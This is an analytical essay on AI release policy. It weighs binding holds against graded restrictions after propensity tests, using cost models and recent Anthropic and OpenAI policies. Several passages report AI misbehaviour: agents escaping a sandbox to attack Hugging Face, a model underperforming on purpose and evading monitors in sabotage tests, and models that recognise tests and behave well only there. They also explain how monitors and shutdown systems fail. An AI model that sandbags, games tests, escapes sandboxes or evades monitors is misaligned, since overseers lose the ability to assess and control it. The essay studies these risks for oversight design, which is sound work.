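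Judgement can also prevent needless holds. If a model misbehaves only because the command for ending a task is broken, a sensible person will fix the test before drawing conclusions, while a rule based on the score would still trigger a hold.

It is also unclear whether propensities are ready for firm rules. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists five conditions a risk should meet before the company tracks it and attaches firm requirements to it, and one is that the risk must be measurable. A propensity meets that condition if a test only has to produce a repeatable score, but probably not if the score has to predict behaviour in real use.

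A drafter can use rules for some decisions and judgement for others. In the worked example, test A flags 70 unacceptable models and 180 acceptable ones. Suppose a panel can overrule the trigger and release some of them. Releasing an acceptable model saves 1, and releasing an unacceptable one costs 19. The panel therefore reduces the total cost only if it is at least 7.4 times as likely to release an acceptable model as an unacceptable one. A panel that released 60% of the acceptable models and only 10% of the unacceptable ones would seem quite competent, but it would save 108 and cost 133.

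Now suppose the panel can only add holds. Test A passes 30 unacceptable models and 720 acceptable ones. Stopping one of the 30 avoids an error cost of 19, while stopping one of the 720 adds an error cost of 1. The panel's holds therefore reduce the total error cost if it is more than about 1.3 times as likely to stop an unacceptable model as an acceptable one. With these costs, the developer should give its staff broad freedom to stop a model that passed and very little freedom to release one that failed. The case for this asymmetry would weaken at lower cost ratios.

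### Anthropic's dropped pause pledge

The best-known attempt to bind a company in advance, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, concerned capabilities, not propensities. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version, published in September 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. The original wording was less direct. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes it as stating that the system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if scaling outpaced the company's safety procedures.

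Version 3.0 removed the pledge on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes the change as a move from a binary trigger to more flexible responses. Anthropic replaced the pledge with public safety goals, which it will grade openly but does not treat as hard commitments, and promised a risk report every three to six months. It also made some commitments that apply only if competitors do the same.

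One reason Anthropic (2026) gave was that its models had come close to some capability thresholds, but it could not tell whether they had crossed them. In biology, the models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time the studies ended.

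This argument against binding rules is weaker than it first appears. When Anthropic was unsure, it treated the lack of proof of safety as a reason to apply the stricter safeguards, and the policy still worked inside the company. The uncertainty mainly undermined Anthropic's hope that clear results would persuade governments and other companies to act too.

The other reasons concerned acting alone. Anthropic argued that if it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It had also expected governments to help with the most demanding safeguards, but they had moved slowly. One such safeguard is protecting a model's weights from the most capable state attackers, which a RAND report described as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but it thought this would betray the policy's purpose.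 Removing the pledge openly was more honest than redefining it, though neither option would have kept the company bound.

Many outsiders concluded that Anthropic had broken its word by dropping the pledge. thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some people now consider AI companies' safety commitments worthless. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI companies, wrote that he would feel betrayed if he had ever believed in the policy. A reader of the post's LessWrong copy reasonably asked where Yudkowsky had called the policy empty beforehand.

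Defenders reply that the pledge was never unconditional. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the change on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. It also concedes that readers could easily think Anthropic had bound itself.

A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* discussed an earlier description of such commitments, which promised to delay development "if needed" until safeguards were ready. The commenter thought it would be strange to read an unwritten exception into this for when competitors carried on. Informed readers disagreed about whether the promise required a company to pause alone, the case that mattered most. A trigger should state any exception for competitors next to the promise and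 specify who decides whether it applies.

Anthropic never had to stop a frontier model under the pledge. It revised the pledge before reaching the levels where it expected to be unable to comply, so the episode is not a test of how well a binding hold works. But it does show that a company's binding rule may last less than three years if the company can rewrite it. As long as Anthropic controlled the text, the only penalty for changing it was public criticism.

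The training delays at Anthropic and OpenAI later in 2026 also weakened the claim that one company cannot slow down by itself, since neither had a guarantee that its rivals would wait. But these delays were short, and each company chose when to start and end them. A company that pledges to pause for as long as necessary gives up much more.

### Who should decide

In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) argues that OpenAI was probably right to hold GPT-6.1 Astra but should not have been the one to decide. After the news, some users said they would switch to Anthropic's models. Jackson doubts that less careful competitors would make the same choice, and he wants a regulatory framework under which governments assess models and decide whether they are safe enough to release.

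The AI companies accept part of this argument. Anthropic's policy says it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must make a safety argument and whether that argument is adequate. Amodei has since proposed legislation that would include risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes shared safety standards. The company would want developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before a model exceeds a set capability limit. According to the Greek technology site InfoCom, the proposal doesn't specify how anyone would enforce the limits or what governments would do. OpenAI's preferred measure is perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories. Outsiders also can't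 verify the company's published values, because they come from its internal code. An outside authority would likewise be unable to verify a propensity score that only the developer could reproduce.

A government can also make mistakes, as the White House's shutdown of two Claude models in June 2026 suggests. Regulators are biased toward delay because the public is more likely to blame them for approving a harmful product than for delaying a useful one. Moving the decision to a regulator might therefore replace too many mistaken releases with too many mistaken holds. If a mistaken release is 19 times as bad as a mistaken hold, that could be an improvement, but it would still hold back more safe models.

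The drafter can divide the decision into parts. Setting the limit is a value judgement about harm to other people, so the developer should not do it alone. The developer knows its model best and has to help run the tests, but someone independent should choose at least some of the scenarios and confirm the score. The developer should always be able to hold a model on its own, but if the trigger has fired, an outside body should have to agree before the developer releases it.

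No such body has the authority or access to do this today. Until one does, a developer could give the role by contract to an evaluator or to a board committee whose members do not benefit from the release. Both would be less independent than a regulator, since the company pays the evaluator and shapes the committee, but they would be harder to overrule than an internal safety team whose recommendations the leadership can reject.

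### Overrides and appeals

Every binding trigger needs an appeal process, because some alarms will come from broken tests. An appeal should challenge the result, for example by showing that the grader misread transcripts or that the model had no way to end the task. The developer would then repair the test and rerun it with the same cut-off while the hold stays in place. Complaints that the cut-off is too strict should go to whoever revises the rule and should not affect the current hold.

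An appeals panel needs reliable records to decide whether a test the model failed was faulty. OpenAI recommends storing agents' transcripts so that nobody can alter them later, which The Indian Express describes as a way to support incident investigations. These transcripts would help the panel too. The panel should also see the tests the model passed, because a flaw in the test software may also have produced false passes.

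An override is more drastic, because it releases a model even though the result stands. Some situations might justify one, such as an attack on hospitals that only the held model can help stop. The rule should require the decision-makers to name the evidence or circumstances that the drafter did not foresee. Losses from the delay would not qualify, because the drafter knew about them when setting the threshold. An override should also cover only the use that justifies it and expire on a fixed date.

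OpenAI's proposed procedure for training runs lets any one manager veto a run. That seems better than a majority vote when a mistaken approval is the worse error. But three managers who read the same safety case are not independent checks, because they may all miss a bad result that the case omits. At least one should have access to the underlying transcripts and no responsibility for the schedule.

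OpenAI also proposes holding the executives in charge of a run accountable for its safety case, including in their performance reviews. This would give them a personal reason to take the case seriously. It could also discourage them from reporting problems, unless the company punishes concealment more than delay.

Lastly, the developer should publish every override with its reasons and track how the model behaves after release. If several models released this way behave well, the trigger may be too strict. The developer should not use this evidence to estimate the false-positive rate for all held models, because a panel will release the models that look safest. But these cases would still provide some of the only direct evidence about models that failed the test.

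## Graded responses compared with a binary hold

A graded response is a set of measures between full release and full hold, matched to the strength of the evidence. An override that covers a single use and expires on a fixed date is already a compromise between the two. Developers can plan such compromises before a model fails a test rather than improvising them afterward.

### What each measure limits

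| Measure | What it limits | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| More testing | Uncertainty about the model | Faults that every test overlooks |
| Short delay | How soon harm can begin | Faults that nobody looks for in the meantime |
| Release to selected users | How many people use the model | Harm to outsiders |
| Fewer tools or permissions | What the model can damage | False reports and bad advice |
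| Closer monitoring | How long misbehaviour continues | Whatever the monitor fails to recognise |
| Staged expansion with a way back | How much harm occurs before withdrawal | Faults too rare to appear on a small scale |

OpenAI used several of these measures for GPT-6 Astra. It delayed parts of the model's development, planned to limit advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers at first, and applied stricter refusals to accounts it considered risky. It also added a monitor that can interrupt the model's work. In ChatGPT and Codex, the user may then have to review the action before the task continues. If another company's software is using the model through OpenAI's API, the task stops.

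OpenAI says these checks will sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including long-running agents and tasks that don't seem related to cybersecurity. So graded responses have false positives too, but each one delays one user, while a mistaken hold keeps the model from every customer.

A developer can also restart paused work with fewer permissions. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused research jobs in which frontier models could run code or use tools with internet access. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI later restored a more limited way to run code and assessed individual jobs before letting them resume. When OpenAI restarted training on 1 October, after its second pause, it cut the models off from the internet, according to The Insider.

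Staged expansion works best against faults that are fairly common. Suppose customers would give a model a million tasks a day and one task in 10,000 leads to a serious incident. A full release causes 100 incidents a day, while a release limited to 1% of the tasks causes one. If the developer takes three days to notice the problem and withdraw the model, the small release causes three incidents instead of 300.

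But ruling out a fault that appears once in a million tasks requires about three million tasks without an incident, which would take 300 days at the 1% stage. The early users may also be unrepresentative. Anthropic's first Mythos partners used the model to defend their own systems, so a good record with them would be weak evidence of how it behaves for a careless user.

### Three actions instead of two

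In the worked example, a mistaken hold costs 1 and a mistaken release costs 19. Suppose the developer can also release the model with restrictions. A restricted release costs 0.3 if the model is acceptable, because some customers lose access to the model or some of its tools. It costs 5 if the model is unacceptable, because the restrictions prevent only some of the harm. As before, p is the probability that the model is unacceptable.

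| Action | Cost if acceptable | Cost if unacceptable | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | 0 | 19 | 19p |
| Restricted release | 0.3 | 5 | 0.3 + 4.7p |
| Hold | 1 | 0 | 1 − p |

Restricted release costs less than full release when p is above 0.3/14.3, or 2.1%. It costs less than a hold when p is below 0.7/5.7, or 12.3%. The single threshold of 5% is therefore replaced by a range, from 2.1% to 12.3%, in which the developer should choose restricted release.

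At a 10% base rate, a model that fails test A has a 28% chance of being unacceptable, so the developer should still hold it. A model that passes has a 4% chance and should get a restricted release. With test B, the weaker test, the chances are 14.3% after a fail and 8.9% after a pass, so the developer should take the same two actions.

| Policy | Expected cost with test A | Expected cost with test B |
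|---|---|---|
| Best choice using only hold and full release | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Hold after a positive, restrict after a negative | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| Restrict every model | 0.77 | 0.77 |

The middle option helps with both tests, but for different reasons. Acting on the result of test A gives an error cost 0.22 lower than restricting every model, while for test B the difference is only about 0.02. Almost all of the improvement with test B therefore comes from the restrictions, and a developer with such a weak test could restrict every model regardless of the result and do nearly as well.

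This depends on how well the restrictions work. If they reduce the harm from an unacceptable model from 19 to just 15, restricted release is better than full release only when p is above 7.0%, and better than a hold only when p is below 4.5%. No value of p satisfies both conditions, so restricted release is never the best choice.

There is a simple check for this. If restricted release costs a for an acceptable model and u for an unacceptable one, it is the best choice at some probability only if

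a / C_FP + u / C_FN < 1.

Here a / C_FP is the cost of the restrictions as a share of the cost of a mistaken hold, and u / C_FN is the share of the harm that the restrictions fail to remove. The restrictions are worth considering only if the sum is below 1. It is 0.56 in the main example and 1.09 with the weaker restrictions. Restrictions that cost 30% as much as a mistaken hold must therefore remove more than 30% of the harm. Taking away a coding agent's tools might remove nearly all of the harm, but if it also makes the agent useless, customers lose about as much as they would in a hold.

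### Restrictions that fail when the test fails

The developer needs to know how well the restrictions work on unacceptable models that passed the test, since those are the unacceptable models it will release. The restrictions may be less effective on these models than on unacceptable models in general. For example, a model that misleads a grader by leaving its plans out of its written reasoning may also mislead a monitor that reads the same reasoning.

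Suppose an unacceptable model that passes test A still causes a harm of 15 under restrictions. Holding the models that fail and restricting those that pass then gives a loss of 0.85, compared with 0.75 if those that pass are released without restrictions. Restrictions are the best choice after a pass only if the remaining harm is below 11.8 with test A or below 7.2 with test B. Restrictions must be more effective with test B, the weaker test, because more unacceptable models pass it.

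A test's weak validity is a reason to prefer a graded response only if the restrictions work without relying on that test. Limits on access come closest to this, because an agent that has no password for a company's live database cannot easily delete the database, whether or not it realised it was being tested earlier.

Even these limits can fail with a very capable model. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had escaped a sandbox, and OpenAI concluded from the incident that it should not rely on sandboxing alone. The company now has teams of its strongest models try to break out of its research systems. These tests should find many weaknesses, but a model inclined to escape later would have an incentive to withhold the best route.

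OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes tests in which researchers pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade monitoring. The model could deliberately underperform without detection, and it sometimes evaded the company's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks. These results show that Astra can hide its behavior when asked, but they don't measure how often it would choose to. OpenAI also found no sign that the model hides reasoning in ordinary text, which suggests that the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

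OpenAI's new monitoring system checks a model's internal activity and tool use as well as what it writes, according to Business Today. When OpenAI replayed the records of the Hugging Face attack, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. The result is encouraging, but OpenAI built the system after it knew how the attack had happened, so a new kind of attack would be a harder test.

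The training incident on 20 September was closer to such a test. The monitor flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. But NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that the run was expected to stop automatically but did not, and that staff shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later. A developer that counted on its monitor to stop misbehaviour within minutes would have greatly underestimated the remaining harm.

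OpenAI's new shutdown system, Control Room, addresses that failure. It cuts off a research job's access to the model, so it does not need the job's own software to respond to a command. Raj adds that if Control Room breaks down, it blocks all requests. Control Room still can't stop anything that neither the monitor nor a person has detected.

### When more testing is worth the delay

More testing is often the least controversial response to a doubtful result. It is worth the delay only if the new result could change what the developer does and the benefit of that change would outweigh the harm from the delay.

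If a mistaken six-week hold counts as a loss of 1, each day of delay to an acceptable model is a loss of 1/42. Suppose a model has failed test A, and the developer is considering a second test of the same quality with independent errors. Even if the model passes the second test, it has a 12.7% chance of being unacceptable, which is just above the 12.3% limit for restricted release. The developer should therefore hold the model whatever the second test shows, so the test isn't worth any delay.

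For a model that has passed test A, the second test can change the decision. Another pass lowers the chance that the model is unacceptable from 4% to 1.5%, which is low enough for full release. A failure raises it to 12.7%, which is high enough for a hold. The table shows the longest delay such a test would justify.

| Second test, after a pass on test A | Choice of hold or full release | Restricted release also available |
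|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 15 days | 3 days |
| Shares a blind spot with test A | 1 day | None |

In the bottom row, 20% of unacceptable models recognise both tests and behave well in them, while test A still catches 70% of unacceptable models overall. If a model passes test A, the chance that it is unacceptable is 3.6% if it also passes the second test, and only 5.7% if it fails. Both figures are in the range for restricted release, so the developer would restrict the release either way.

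Restricted release also reduces the value of the independent test, from 15 days of delay to three, because it already protects the developer from the worst consequences of a mistake. But it also lets the developer test the model while selected customers are using it, so waiting for the result doesn't add to those customers' losses.

Restricted use can also provide evidence that invented scenarios can't. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks that the company gave to a limited group of its own staff, who found new kinds of failure that its pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and built new tests from these failures. The old tests would probably have missed them again if rerun.

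Developers can look for further evidence outside the model's behaviour in tests, such as its training data, which the model cannot change even if it recognises a test scenario. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Goodfire will analyse OpenAI's models during training runs, and that Apollo Research will have access to training data, behaviour that OpenAI's systems have flagged, and records of interventions.

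These sources of evidence can still depend on each other. According to thezvi, Apollo will assess whether training encouraged models to undermine safeguards, whether tests bring out such behaviour, whether it has occurred in internal use, and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. If the reasoning is hard to detect, a clean record from internal use is also less reassuring.

### OpenAI's staged safeguards

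In November 2026 OpenAI described a graded system that covers the whole life of a model. The system has three stages, and a model must pass a safety review to move from one to the next.

| Stage | Who uses the model | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers, in isolated environments | Sandboxing and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | OpenAI's staff, for practical work | Alignment, system controls and monitoring |
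| External deployment | Customers | Alignment, system controls and monitoring |

During research, OpenAI limits the privileges of the software the model runs in, uses a virtual machine to separate that software from the underlying computer, and disconnects the whole cluster from the internet. At each stage, OpenAI considers whether the protections together are sufficient for the model's abilities and access. A bad propensity result could therefore keep a model in research without ending work on it.

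This approach fits the three-action calculation well. OpenAI restricts a model most when it knows least about it, and gives it more access as evidence accumulates. OpenAI can also learn of failures during staff use before customers encounter them.

The weakness is that OpenAI relies more on the model's alignment by the time customers use it. Isolation limits the damage even if OpenAI has misjudged the model's propensities, but the company has to relax it for the model to do useful work. Propensity tests are supposed to measure alignment, so a test that wrongly clears a model would do the most harm at this last stage. Monitoring gives some protection, and the company has extended it to all tool use by customers' copies of Astra, but OpenAI's own tests raise doubts about monitoring too.

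OpenAI has not published what evidence it requires at each step. It says its decisions "may be reviewed" with its internal Safety Advisory Group, so it is unclear when a review is required.

### Fixed waiting periods

A waiting period can restrict a model without any propensity score. Anthropic adopted one as an experiment in November 2026. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier of capabilities, the company will not use it for research on making future models more capable. Safety research is exempt, according to *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a critical article reposted by Freedom Bunker. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could lengthen over time.

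Amodei wants a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days. Gupta's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* quotes him comparing the wait to a "control rod", the part of a nuclear reactor that slows the reaction. The wait is meant to give people time to study each model before it speeds up work on the next. According to Freedom Bunker, a qualified agency could extend it.

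Because the rule delays every frontier model, a model can't avoid the delay by recognising a test, and a company under pressure can't avoid it by dismissing a bad result as a false alarm. Staff also know about the delay in advance and can plan around it. The drawback is that acceptable models have to wait too.

The developer must also still decide what to do after the 14-day wait. If nobody examines the model during that time, or if staff only repeat a test that the model recognises, the developer will learn nothing new, and the wait would only delay a misaligned model's work on its successor by two weeks.

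In the worked example, a 14-day wait before release would cost 0.33 for each acceptable model. For models that pass test A, the wait would be worthwhile only if it exposed at least 42% of the unacceptable ones. A 60-day wait would cost 1.43 for each acceptable model and would not be worthwhile even if it exposed all the unacceptable ones. But under Anthropic's rule, the company can still sell the model during the wait, so the wait costs less than a delayed release. The harm the rule addresses may also be much larger, because a fault could affect every later model.

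Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait far too short. He supposes that self-improving AI, once it takes off, would still need six more generations of Claude to reach a critical level. Six waits of 14 days would add only 12 weeks, while waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months, a more serious slowdown. Others reject the approach. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) quotes the US congressman Greg Casar, who wants to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control, whereas a waiting period would only postpone it.

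Even a fixed wait needs some measurement, because someone has to decide which models advance the frontier and when their training has ended. A developer could train a model in small steps and argue that no single step was large enough to trigger the wait. Still, capabilities and training dates are easier to check than a model's tendency to deceive.

Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its safety and security measures catch up. This hold depends on the company's safeguards rather than a propensity score. Unlike the 14-day wait, it has no fixed end, so Anthropic has to judge when the safeguards are good enough.

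### Objections to graded measures

Graded responses make bargaining easier. When the only choices are hold and release, asking to release a model that failed is a drastic request. With several grades in between, a manager can ask for one small concession at a time, and these can add up to full release. Competition may add to the pressure for concessions. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, as long as overall risk does not increase.

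But a middle option also reduces the harm done by giving in. Compared with holding a model that failed test A, releasing it raises the average error cost by 4.6, while a restricted release raises it by 0.9. If bargaining always stopped at restricted release, graded responses would do more harm than a binary rule only if they made bargaining succeed more than five times as often. A drafter can also make a series of concessions harder to obtain by requiring new evidence, of a kind chosen in advance, for every step towards full release.

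**Temporary restrictions become permanent.** Once a restricted model earns some revenue, the developer has less reason to determine whether it is acceptable. If restricting an acceptable model for six weeks costs 0.3 times as much as holding it for six weeks, restricting it for 20 weeks costs as much as the six-week hold. An unacceptable model continues to do some harm while restricted.

The restrictions should therefore have an end date, and the rule has to specify what happens then. If the restrictions lapse, the developer can get a full release by waiting. If the model returns to a hold unless new evidence supports a wider release, the developer has a reason to collect that evidence. A return to a hold could disrupt customers who depend on the model, so they should know the date from the start.

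**A binary rule is easier to verify** because anyone can see whether a model is on sale. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a monitor works, or whether a company used a new model for research on the tenth day of a 14-day wait. CIOL notes that OpenAI has not disclosed how often Control Room has stopped a job or how many false alerts have led to an intervention. Without these figures, outsiders cannot estimate the costs of a restricted release.

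thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, worries that companies could game the risk reports Amodei wants the law to require, and that compulsory tests and audits might have no teeth. A graded response that exists only in such a report would have the same problem. This is a good reason to prefer measures that leave public traces, such as a limited list of customers or a missing tool, to promises of closer attention. Evaluators working inside the company could check the rest, provided that they have access to the monitoring records and may publish what they find.

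### A fixed hold line with graded measures below it

A developer can combine the two approaches by setting a score above which it must hold a model and using graded measures for models below it. The "High" and "Critical" levels in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework form a similar structure for capabilities.

Adding restricted release as an option changes the best cut-off for a hold. When test A's scores follow the bell curves used earlier and the only choices are hold and full release, the best cut-off stops 45% of acceptable models and has an expected cost of 0.61. If restricted release is also available, the best rule has two cut-offs.

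| Score on the test | Response | Share of acceptable models | Share of unacceptable models |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Hold | 20% | 70% |
| Middle | Restricted release | 50% | 27% |
| Low | Full release | 30% | 3% |

This rule has an error cost of 0.51. It also holds fewer than half as many acceptable models as the best binary rule, because the developer can release a model with restrictions instead of holding it. Developers who find a strict hold line intolerable could therefore accept this rule more easily.

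The bottom row is the least trustworthy part of the rule. It assumes that models with very low scores are well behaved, but an unacceptable model that recognises the test can score just as low. If 20 of the 100 unacceptable models did this, a model with a low score would have at least a 7% chance of being unacceptable, well above the 2.1% limit for full release. When the test is doubtful, a high score should still be enough to trigger a hold, but full release should require a different kind of evidence, such as a good record in restricted use.

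Amodei's proposed legislation similarly combines fixed and graded measures. As Gupta describes it, every new frontier model would face a waiting period before it could help build its successor, audits could block unsafe models, and companies could not train or deploy more capable systems without meeting corresponding safety standards. Such standards are hard to write for propensities because the tests may not predict behaviour in real use.

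The hold line also depends on the base rate, and a combined rule is especially useful when unacceptable models are rare. With ten models a year and a base rate of 2%, holding every model that failed test A would mean about two holds a year, nearly all of them mistakes. With the best pair of cut-offs for that base rate, the developer would restrict about two models a year and hold one every four or five years. About four in five of those holds would still be mistakes, but they would be rare enough that the developer might be willing to keep the rule. It would have to settle on a base rate before seeing any results.
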